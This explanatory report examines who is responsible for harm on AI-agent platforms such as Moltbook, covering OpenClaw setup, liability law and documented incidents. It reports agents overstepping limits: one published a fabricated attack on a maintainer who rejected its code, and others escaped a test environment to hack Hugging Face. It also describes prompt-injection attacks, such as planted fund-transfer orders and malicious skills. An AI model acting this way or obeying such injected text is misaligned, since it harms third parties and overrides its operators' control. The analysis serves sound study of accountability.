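# Who Is Responsible for Harm on Platforms Populated by AI Agents

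## What an agent-populated platform is, and who stands behind each account

An agent-populated platform is an online service on which AI agents run most of the accounts that post, comment and vote. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. It can use tools, post messages and run commands on a computer without asking a person to approve each step. The main example is Moltbook, a discussion forum modeled on Reddit that opened in January 2026 and now belongs to Meta. Anyone may read Moltbook, but under its rules only agents may write there.

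The agents read one another's posts, and some act on what they read, often with access to their owners' files, email and accounts. When this causes harm, several people and companies have usually contributed to it, and most of them have never dealt with one another. Working out who should be held responsible starts with establishing who set the agent up, what instructions that person gave it, and how much they left it to decide.

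### How an agent joins Moltbook

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free and open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Early reports call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. OpenClaw runs on a computer the user controls, sends text to a separate language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and carries out the actions the model's replies call for. It adds what the model lacks on its own, chiefly a memory, a schedule and tools. The operator, the person or firm that sets up an agent and keeps it running, gives it orders through an ordinary messaging app. Moltbook calls the operator the "owner".

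OpenClaw gains abilities through skills, which are add-on files of instructions, sometimes with code, that anyone can write and share. Joining Moltbook means installing one. The programmer Simon Willison described the procedure two days after the launch, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026):

1. The operator sends the agent a link to a public instruction file on Moltbook's site and asks it to follow the file.
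2. The agent downloads that file and some companion files. They contain ready-made commands for Moltbook's API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another.
3. The agent registers an account with one of these commands and sends the operator a claim link.
4. The operator posts a message on X to prove ownership. This ties the agent to an X account, which may or may not carry a real name.
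5. The agent adds an entry to its own list of periodic tasks. If at least four hours have passed since its last visit, it must fetch a second file from Moltbook and follow it.

After that, the operator does not need to do anything. The agent runs on a schedule, checking the feed and posting, commenting, voting or following other agents through the API. The interval varies, but Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, spoke of a visit about every 30 minutes.

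Unlike an ordinary forum, which stores what people send it, Moltbook also publishes instructions that many agents periodically fetch and carry out, and its owner can change them at any time. This gives the site unusual control over its users' machines. Willison warned that the owner might turn dishonest or an intruder might change the file. Even harmless instructions have visible effects. The early file suggested topics for posts, such as something the agent had helped "your human" with. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that only about 2.5 percent of posts matched these suggestions, but those posts drew 38 upvotes on average, compared with 8 for the rest.

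### A short history, and how many agents there are

Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he explained the idea to an OpenClaw agent, and they soon had a working prototype. Within five days Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The site went offline for about 44 hours in its first week, after researchers and reporters found its database open to anyone. On 10 March Meta said it had agreed to buy the company (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). Meta hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, and did not disclose the price (Fortune, 2026). Days later Moltbook issued new terms of service. These made users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today, a Korean outlet relaying a Business Insider report.

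The size of the population depends on what one counts. On 6 June 2026 Moltbook claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about 7 percent, were "human-verified". A program can register accounts in a loop, so the larger figure is a poor measure of the population. Researchers who collected the site's posts found numbers close to the smaller figure. The archive behind *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study of language on the site, held 179,062 agents by 6 May. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) counted 181,585 that had posted or commented by 15 June. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) gives the most recent figure, about 185,000 active agents, and covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The collection methods differ, and some activity is missing because Moltbook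 restricted its API in February, but the number of agents that have ever written anything seems to have grown little since the spring.

Even fewer agents stay active. Lai and colleagues found 30,076 that had been around for at least 15 days, posted on a regular schedule and produced at least ten posts or comments.

Platforms comparable to Moltbook exist but are smaller or more closed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists Chirper.ai, a social network of roughly 65,000 AI accounts that run on preset models and lack memories of their own. It also lists research simulations of 25 and about 1,000 agents. MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, lets agents create profiles and screen matches on behalf of people. Moltbook differs on questions of responsibility because thousands of unrelated operators each bring their own agent, with its own model, instructions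 and access.

### What the operator fixes and what stays open

An OpenClaw agent takes its character from a few plain text files on the operator's machine. In *When Agents Talk*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) names the three that matter most. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and beliefs. HEARTBEAT.md lists what it should do each time it wakes. MEMORY.md carries information from one session to the next. Together, the files can determine which subjects the agent discusses, what tone it uses, how often it posts and how it treats other agents.

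These files do not settle the wording of any particular post, or what the agent will read, which depends on Moltbook's feed and on what strangers have written that day. The software also adds to the memory file as it works, so some of the text that steers the agent next month may be text its operator has never seen. Unless the operator has set limits, the files also leave open what the agent does away from Moltbook, and OpenClaw can read local files, install skills from outside sources and run commands. Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do. In February 2026 he discovered that it had opened a MoltMatch profile and begun screening dates, which he had never explicitly asked it to do.

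*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's behaviour as the joint product of the underlying model, the platform's skill files and the operator's prompt, which is the only one of the three that the operator writes.

### The dispute over autonomy

In its first week, Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans or proposed a private language. Whether agents actually wrote them matters for responsibility, because a person who types a defamatory post and sends it through an agent's account is the author of that post.

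There is good evidence of human involvement. Platformer reported that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake, and that several appeared to promote commercial services. In a February report by Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz said that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one. Moltbook has since added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but 10a Labs noted that a person can still solve it, by hand or with a language model, and then post through the API.

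Li tried to estimate what share of accounts were influenced by humans. An agent that follows its timetable should post at regular intervals, and occasional prompts from a person should make those intervals less regular. Li therefore calculated each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by their average. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and 29.9 percent in between.

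These shares deserve less weight than they have received, because an agent can post irregularly without a person involved. An agent that wakes on a perfect schedule but posts on a random one in five visits would score about 0.9, and it would score below 0.5 only if it posted on more than three visits in four. Crashes and closed laptops also make posting less regular. Li's main check on the method was the shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed a new access key. But the paper gives two contradictory accounts of what followed. In one, irregular accounts returned first and made up 87.7 percent of those posting in the first six hours. In the other, scheduled agents resumed before their operators had re-engaged. The timing scores also showed no association with promotional wording or with the characteristics of the owners' X accounts.

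Li's finding about the viral themes has a similar weakness. Li traced six of the themes to the first account that posted on each, and found that none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. But only four of them had a usable timing score, and four random accounts from Li's sample would include no autonomous accounts about half the time.

The first argument for real agent activity is volume. According to the German broadcaster DW, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that comments arrive too fast and in too great a number for people to be writing them all. A simple script could still produce that volume, however. 10a Labs recorded a burst of about 5,000 posts in one minute, which looks like spam software rather than agents reading a feed. For more direct evidence, Alexander connected an agent to Moltbook and found that its posts read much like everyone else's, according to Platformer. This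 makes it plausible that unattended agents wrote most of the ordinary material, though it doesn't establish who wrote any given post.

### Delegated agency

10a Labs uses the term "delegated agency" for the usual arrangement, in which a person writes the instructions and an automated system carries them out among other agents, in circumstances the person did not foresee. The term seems to describe a working relationship, much as an employment contract does, without settling whether the system is a puppet or acts freely.

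 An employer does not dictate every sentence an employee writes, yet has still chosen the job, the instructions and the keys to the office.

The best evidence of how operators behave comes from interviews and a survey by Lai and colleagues. Of the 53 survey respondents, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. They adjusted source material, memory, personas and model settings. One man interviewed ran his agent for promotion and "didn't really care too much about what it was saying", as long as it earned votes and nobody flagged it as spam. Another avoided giving his agent a narrow task because he wanted to see what would emerge. Neither man dictated everything his agent did, but the agents didn't choose their own purposes.

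The sample overrepresents attentive operators. The survey went only to owners of agents whose posts stood out, and fewer than one in five replied. People who set up an agent and forgot about it are probably missing. Moltbook also keeps no record of whether an owner drafted a post, so some of these agents may have had more help than their owners reported.

Li and colleagues, in the study that compared Moltbook with Chirper.ai, found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with. How their posts changed over time seemed to depend on the model or the initial prompt. But 34 of the 50 owners who answered the survey question on this thought other agents' reactions had influenced their own agents quite a bit or a great deal. The disagreement matters less for harm than it might seem, because an agent can keep the same style and interests for months and still carry out a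 hostile instruction on a single visit.

Delegated agency does not apply when a person writes an account's posts directly or when an intruder has taken over an agent's key. In other cases, it focuses attention on the decisions the operator actually made, which are far more often about setup, access and supervision than about individual posts.

### Who may have to answer

A hostile instruction usually reaches an agent by prompt injection, in which someone places text where the agent will read it and words it so that the agent will obey. This works because a language model receives its operator's orders and a stranger's post as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Willison calls the combination that makes an agent dangerous in this way the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted material, and the ability to send information out. An OpenClaw agent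 on Moltbook can easily have all three.

Six parties may then come into question.

| Party | On Moltbook | What the party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or firm that set up the agent | Its instructions, its access to files and accounts, and how closely anyone watches it |
| Platform | Moltbook, under Meta | The instruction files, the feed, and the rules for joining and removal |
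| Model developer | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others | How the model responds to instructions, including hostile ones |
| Maker of the agent software | The OpenClaw Foundation, for OpenClaw | Tools, memory and default permissions |
| Skill author | Anyone who publishes a skill | The instructions and code that an agent installs |
| Outside manipulator | Anyone who plants text for agents to obey | The content and placing of the prompt injection |

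The roles can overlap. A manipulator may write both the skill and the post that advertises it, and may also run agents on the same platform. Meta trains its own language models, so it would be both the platform and the model developer for an agent that used one.

### Three senses of "responsible"

Suppose the owner of a small online shop runs an agent that answers customers' emails, and also lets it visit Moltbook. The agent reads a post there recommending a skill for sorting order records, and installs it. The skill includes an instruction to copy the customer file to an outside server. The agent follows it, which gives a stranger a customer's name, address and order history.

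Causal responsibility concerns whose conduct contributed to the leak. A common test is whether the leak would have happened without that conduct. The shop owner gave the agent the file, Moltbook displayed the post, OpenClaw allowed the installation, the skill's author wrote the planted line, and the model followed it. The test implicates almost everyone involved, so it cannot by itself settle who is responsible.

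Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what each party knew or should have known and whether it could reasonably have acted otherwise. The skill's author intended the leak. The shop owner did not, but chose to give a program that reads text from strangers access to customer records. How much blame the owner deserves for that choice depends on what a careful shopkeeper would have understood about the risk. A model developer deserves less blame if it worked hard to make its model resist planted instructions than if it did not try.

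Legal responsibility concerns who must pay compensation or face a penalty under the law. US, EU and UK law do not treat an AI agent as a legal person, so a claim has to be made against a human being or a firm. Someone can be legally responsible without being to blame, and the reverse. A statute may hold the shop to its duties over customer data even though a criminal tricked its agent. The platform that displayed the post may have the protection of a safe harbour, a rule that frees a host from liability if it meets stated conditions. The skill's author may be fully liable but impossible to find. Moltbook's terms assign responsibility to the shop owner, but they are an agreement between the shop owner and Moltbook that the customer never signed.

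## The harms recorded so far

The leak in the shop example began with a stranger's post. Other harms happen differently, and who suffers depends largely on what the agent does.

When an agent posts something harmful, the victim is usually the person it wrote about, who may not have an account on the platform or even have heard of it.

Sometimes an outsider uses planted text or a stolen account key to make the agent serve a purpose its operator did not choose. The operator is usually the first to be harmed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that an attacker may inherit whatever permissions the agent has.

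Sometimes a post leads an agent to act outside the platform. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* lists the likely results, including unauthorized spending, stolen credentials, damaged files and acts carried out in the operator's name. Most of these losses fall on the operator, but other people are harmed when the agent holds their data, as the shop's agent did, or can reach their systems.

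Manipulation and outside action often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a post tricks an agent into upvoting a scam, that is manipulation, though nothing happens outside Moltbook. An agent that deletes its operator's files after reading a sincere but mistaken tip has acted outside Moltbook, but nobody manipulated it, so there is no wrongdoer to pursue.

### The attack on a software maintainer

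The best-documented harm from something an agent published occurred in February 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and on the agent's own blog, not on Moltbook. The main source is *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts by Shambaugh, the man the agent attacked.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project's policy required a human who could show that they understood any new code, and because the maintainers had set this task aside as practice for beginners.

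The agent then researched Shambaugh's contributions and personal information and published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", in which it accused him of prejudice and insecurity, speculated about his motives and presented invented details as fact. Willison noted on 12 February that the agent had posted a link to the article in response to the rejection. The agent later published an apology but left the article up.

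For several days nobody knew whose agent it was, until the operator came forward anonymously and Shambaugh published the explanation. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and it switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Its instructions were to find and fix bugs, respond to comments and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

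By this account, the operator did not order the article or read it before publication. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally, and kept it running until six days after the article appeared. The isolated machine protected the operator's data, but the operator described no comparable safeguard for the people the agent might write about.

The agent's personality file contained nothing overtly malicious. It included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down when the agent was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an "asshole". It also included an invitation for the agent to revise the file, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed. The operator said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. This is the only known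 connection between the attack and an agent-populated platform, and there is no evidence that Moltbook contributed to it.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the article, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. His strongest evidence is the GitHub record, which he compiled with help from a reader. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence that nobody prompted the attack, because the operator could have sent a message at any point. The rest of the evidence depends heavily on an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own part. 404 Media was more cautious and wrote of an "alleged AI agent".

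The damage is also hard to measure. Shambaugh at first called the attack "ineffectual". He was less optimistic in a later post, where he estimated, without counting, that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its article. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the piece and its reporter apologized.

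Shambaugh thought he had contained the damage because he was unusually well prepared. He recognized the author as an agent, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and had time to write a rebuttal the same day. His posts describe harm to his reputation and a good deal of lost time, but no lost job or money. The operator's apology, as quoted by The Decoder, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Whether the operator is liable depends on what the law requires of someone who lets an agent act this freely.

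### The open database

For a time in Moltbook's first week, anyone could obtain the account key of every agent on the site. An attacker with an agent's key can use its account without having to trick the agent. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz describes how it found the flaw.

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database hosting service. The code of Moltbook's web pages contained a Supabase key that any visitor could read. Exposing such a key is normally safe, because it only identifies the project, and separate rules determine which records a visitor may see or change. Moltbook had not set those rules, so anyone using the key had roughly the powers of an administrator. Schlicht had said on X that he had written none of the site's code and had left the work to AI.

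Several kinds of data were open:

- About 1.5 million access tokens, which are the keys agents use to identify themselves to Moltbook. With one, a stranger could post and send messages as that agent.
- About 35,000 email addresses. One table held 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for early access to a planned product for developers.
- Private messages from 4,060 conversations between agents. Some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys, in plain text.

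A visitor could also change existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. This would mainly be vandalism on an ordinary forum, but on Moltbook an intruder could have put instructions in a well-known agent's popular post for thousands of other agents to read.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00, a little over three hours later. The repairs took several rounds. The first, at 23:29, hid the tokens but left posts open to editing for another 75 minutes.

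The flaw mainly put operators at risk. A stranger could have used their agents, and the leaked credentials could have given access to their other accounts. Wiz deleted the data it had collected, but a second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, and others could have found it too. 404 Media reported that the flaw would let anyone take control of agents and post whatever they wanted. It is unknown whether anyone used it to do harm, and no known loss has been traced to it. Posts from those first days are poor evidence against a particular operator, since someone else could have sent them through the operator's account.

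### How much dangerous text agents meet

The open database is a case of exposure, meaning that someone could have been harmed. Injury is actual harm, for example the loss of money, data or reputation. The two largest figures circulating about danger on Moltbook both measure exposure.

*When Agents Talk*, a study by 10a Labs, covers 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February 2026. The company translated posts in other languages into English and used a language model to separate benign posts from the rest. The model then sorted the remaining posts into three classes, placing any post that fitted several in the most serious one.

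| Class | What it covers | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Normal discussion | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | Covert pressure, such as love-bombing, appeals to fear or demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of credentials, harmful technical instructions | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Not benign, no further label | Posts the second stage left unsorted | 513 | 0.22% |

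The study's headline figure is that 18.28 percent of posts were not benign. About 70 percent of those were classed as manipulative, which is the least reliable class. 10a Labs warned that this class may be too broad, and that the labels record a model's judgment of the text, not the writer's verified intent. When its experts checked about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about this class. They also used those posts to improve the model's instructions, so the check was not an independent test of the final version.

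Moltbook's culture makes overcounting of manipulative posts likely. The definition of manipulative includes "anti-human" rhetoric and exclusionary language, and agents there wrote mock manifestos and preached their crustacean religion. A sermon in which an agent promises belonging and asks for obedience fits the definition even if it isn't aimed at any human or agent. Without the manipulative class, the share of posts that were not benign falls to 5.4 percent.

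The malicious class is more reliable because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts the model had flagged. Some offered agents free access to a model through an outside server, which could then read everything the agents sent. Others promoted skills from untrusted sources, asked agents to run a command to join a project, or tried to extract keys. These posts often appeared in ordinary discussions about trading or agent software, so an operator could not avoid them by restricting an agent to respectable topics. However, even this class is mixed, and one of its largest groups, about 180 posts from two accounts, consisted of predictions that civilization would collapse.

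A few accounts can also produce a large part of such a total. 10a Labs identified two spam campaigns on 31 January, before Moltbook introduced its puzzle for new posts. Both used the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had a single operator. One campaign published 5,295 posts offering to trade upvotes under the slogan "No more humans", including 4,999 in a single minute. The other published 1,884 posts, with a peak of 1,018 in a minute, that imitated hidden system instructions to make agents upvote and follow. If the model flagged all 7,179 posts, one person was probably responsible for about a sixth of the posts flagged as not benign.

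The other widely quoted figure is that 18.4 percent of posts contain "action-inducing" language. It comes from *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), which studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. Manik and Wang listed words and phrases that tend to occur in instructions, then counted the posts that contained at least one of them and found 7,173.

The list includes "do", "use", "should" and "how to", so a post in which an agent says it does not know what to do about a slow computer could count as instruction sharing. The method cannot distinguish a dangerous command from a recipe, and it was not designed to detect harmful intent. The figure therefore gives an idea of how often agents write in the language of advice, but little indication of danger. Its closeness to the 18.28 percent from 10a Labs is a coincidence. Manik and Wang would classify a post recommending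 regular backups as action-inducing, while 10a Labs would classify it as benign.

Manik and Wang also found that posts with action-inducing language drew a larger share of warnings from other agents. They read this as an early form of self-regulation. But they identified warnings by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky", which a commenter might also use when discussing a post about security. Among the comments they could classify, endorsements were more common than warnings.

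Neither study shows how many agents read a post, and both count a post once whether it reached thousands or none. Both studies also cover only Moltbook's first weeks. The 10a Labs sample is less than 6 percent of the posts that Garcia and two co-authors had analyzed by October. The proportions could have changed considerably since then, in either direction.

### What is known about actual losses

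A malicious post causes a loss only if an agent reads it, the agent's model follows the instruction, the agent has the access and permissions to carry it out, and the attempt works. 10a Labs did not try to measure any of these steps, and Manik and Wang had no information on whether any agent carried out an instruction.

Attempts to make agents hand over money are well documented. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that attracted other agents with an emotional story about an abusive owner and a promise to reveal the owner's cryptocurrency key. The account's other posts contained planted instructions to transfer funds without asking for confirmation. Some agents recognized the scheme and warned others in the comments. Zenity Labs had not verified that any transfer took place.

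The closest case to an injury of this kind involves fake skills uploaded to ClawHub, OpenClaw's directory of skills. Fortune (2026) described a report by OpenSourceMalware that found 14 of them, all uploaded within days. They posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency but infected computers. One reached the directory's front page and tricked users into pasting a command that downloaded harmful code. The 14 are uploads, not victims. The deception was aimed at least partly at people, and it took place in a software directory rather than on a platform where agents talk to each other.

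As of early December 2026, no documented case had emerged of someone losing a stated sum of money or a known set of data because an agent acted on a post on Moltbook or a similar platform. This is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because they would occur on private computers, where an operator might notice a missing balance without connecting it to something an agent had read. There also seems to be no established place to report them. On 14 November, the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking publicly whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents, and linked to the attack on Shambaugh as an example. Some agents have probably caused losses, given the number of attempts and the access many operators grant, but there is no sound basis for estimating how many.

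Agents have harmed companies outside agent-populated platforms. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had gone onto the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). These incidents show that agents can do serious damage to outsiders, but none of the reports traces them to a post on an agent-populated platform.

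No lawsuit over harm on Moltbook or any other agent-populated platform appears in news coverage up to early December 2026. The closest case is a suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in San Francisco in a complaint dated 29 September, alleging that OpenAI had violated California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on a new state law that prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

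A broader suit followed on 12 November, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further alleged incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Nonprofits brought both suits against companies that develop models, and the organizations whose systems the agents entered are not plaintiffs in either. Neither suit is likely to settle what an individual owes for an agent running on a home computer. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous agents remains an open legal question.

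## The operator: when a person answers for what their agent did

The operator is the obvious person to hold responsible when an agent injures a stranger. The argument rests on four premises: the operator chose to deploy the agent, gains from it, can stop it, and could have foreseen this kind of harm. How well these premises hold depends on what the operator did.

Suppose three people run agents on Moltbook, and each agent posts a false claim that a named local builder cheats customers. The first operator, a rival builder, knew the claim was false and told the agent to post it. The second gave the agent the persona of a fearless consumer champion and let it decide what to post. The third told the agent never to make claims about real people, but it did.

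### Testing the premises

All three chose to deploy an agent, and without that choice the post would not exist. This separates them from bystanders, but it doesn't show that they did anything wrong. Drivers choose to drive, and the law does not blame them for every accident they are involved in.

An operator can be responsible for harm without gaining anything from their agent. Gain is a good reason to make a business pay for the harm it causes, instead of leaving the loss with the people it injures. The rival builder hopes to win customers, but the other two may run their agents out of curiosity. That wouldn't excuse them, since someone who injures a stranger through a hobby owes as much as a business would.

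All three can also switch their agents off. That prevents harm only if they are watching, and many agents post day and night. Operators have more influence at the start, when they write the prompt and usually pick the model. Being able to stop an agent matters most once the operator learns of a harmful post, because letting the agent keep running is then a new decision.

Foreseeability matters most. The rival builder intended the harm. The second operator only needed to foresee that an agent told to expose bad businesses might accuse an innocent one, not the specific post or builder. That is not hard to foresee, since language models are known to invent facts. The third operator's instruction was a precaution, but it also shows that the operator had thought of the danger. The dispute is then whether a written instruction was enough, given that models don't follow instructions reliably and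 the operator could have required approval before each post.

The four premises therefore make a conclusive case against the first operator and a strong case against the second, but they don't settle the main question about the third.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. The standard US account is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that courts often follow. As Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the Restatement requires both parties to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty, and has authority to do what the principal asked and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

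Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., without saying how. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although another would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because a reasonable person in the same position could have believed the boss would accept the cost.

An OpenClaw agent could run the same errand, but it cannot consent to the job or owe duties that a court could enforce against it. More basically, it falls outside the definition because only a person can be a principal or an agent, as DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. A person here means a human being, a corporation or another body that can hold legal rights and obligations. A computer program is an "instrumentality" of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

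This rules out a defense that the third operator might try. An employer is not vicariously liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", a venture of the employee's own outside the job. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not like such an employee, even if it malfunctions in ways neither its designer nor its user anticipated.

DeMott, writing in about 2006, had in mind programs that made deals within fixed limits. Desai and Riedl note that agents built on language models have no obvious limit to the actions they can generate. This makes unexpected actions more common, but the program is still not a person.

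A company can still be another company's agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a discrimination case against Workday, which makes personnel software. A US court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. But the defendant was Workday, a legal person, not the tool.

A court that calls the program an instrumentality knows whose conduct to examine, but the injured builder still needs a theory of liability to show that the conduct was wrongful.

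### Tool, employee, animal or carelessness

Lawyers can draw on several models. The table shows how a court would treat the three operators if it applied each model to AI agents.

| Model | What the injured person must show | Ordered the post | Wrote a vague persona | Forbade such posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The operator used the agent to do the harmful act | Liable | Unclear | Unclear |
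| Employee | The agent did wrong in the course of its work | Liable | Liable | Probably liable, since forbidden acts can still be part of a job |
| Dangerous animal | The agent was of a dangerous kind, or the operator knew that this one was dangerous | Liable | Liable if the condition is met | Liable if the condition is met |
| Negligence | The operator took too little care, and this caused foreseeable harm | Liable, though the wrong is really a deliberate one | Depends on the persona and the supervision | Depends on the precautions |

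The tool model fits the rival builder, because a person who types a libel is its author whatever machine they use. It also suits a business that presents an agent as its own voice. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its customer service software promised a price the airline did not want to offer. The model helps less when a tool does something its user did not intend. When a machine fails, the user's responsibility normally depends on whether they could foresee the failure and took precautions, so in these cases the tool model amounts to a negligence standard.

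The employee model would help victims more. Under the Restatement, as excerpted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was not careless. But this vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and the law does not treat a program as able to commit one.

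The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached the same conclusion for England and Wales in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce published the statement on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce reached this conclusion because one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses an agent. A few relationships also carry duties that nobody can delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm, even if they were not careless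 in using it.

The animal model is the strictest. Traditionally, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was, while the keeper of a dog is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous. The comparison is attractive because an animal, like an AI agent, acts unpredictably, has no legal duties of its own, and is there only because someone chose to keep it. The model would also spare victims from proving what went wrong inside someone else's computer.

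But the rules on animals developed around physical harm such as bites and trampled crops, and extending them to false statements or leaked files would be a large step. They would also treat the careful third operator like the second. English law does not currently go this far. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that, where nobody is at fault and no contract applies, the loss generally stays with the person who suffered it. The main exception is for defective products, and the taskforce thinks it covers AI only inside physical products such as robots.

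That leaves negligence as the model most likely to govern accidental harm. Many scholars doubt that it can handle autonomous systems. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) traces this doubt to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. Negligence does have a serious gap that predates AI. It mainly protects people's bodies and property. Courts are slower to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss, and they leave damaged reputations largely to defamation law.

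### What the English statement and the California statute add

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce summarizes its statement as covering only "non-deliberate AI harms" under English private law, so the statement doesn't address the rival builder. It is more useful for the other two operators. As Enyo Law summarizes it, someone who develops or deploys an AI system would be liable for harm it causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says only that such a person "could be" liable. That wording seems safer, because a claimant must also show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it.

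The test concerns the kind of act, so unpredictability is a poor excuse. If everyone knows that agents sometimes publish false accusations, an operator cannot escape responsibility by showing that nobody could have predicted a particular one. Courts would consider what the system could do, how much autonomy it had, and how closely the operator supervised it or should have.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that English courts can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep information has left the cause of the harm uncertain. An OpenClaw agent's instruction and memory files are stored on the operator's machine, so an operator who deletes them after a complaint may be worse off than one who keeps them.

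The statement does not bind any court, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it. California's AB 316, by contrast, is a statute. It became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), with an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The nonprofit suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relies on it.

California's AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The word "used" is broad enough to include a private person running an agent on a home computer.

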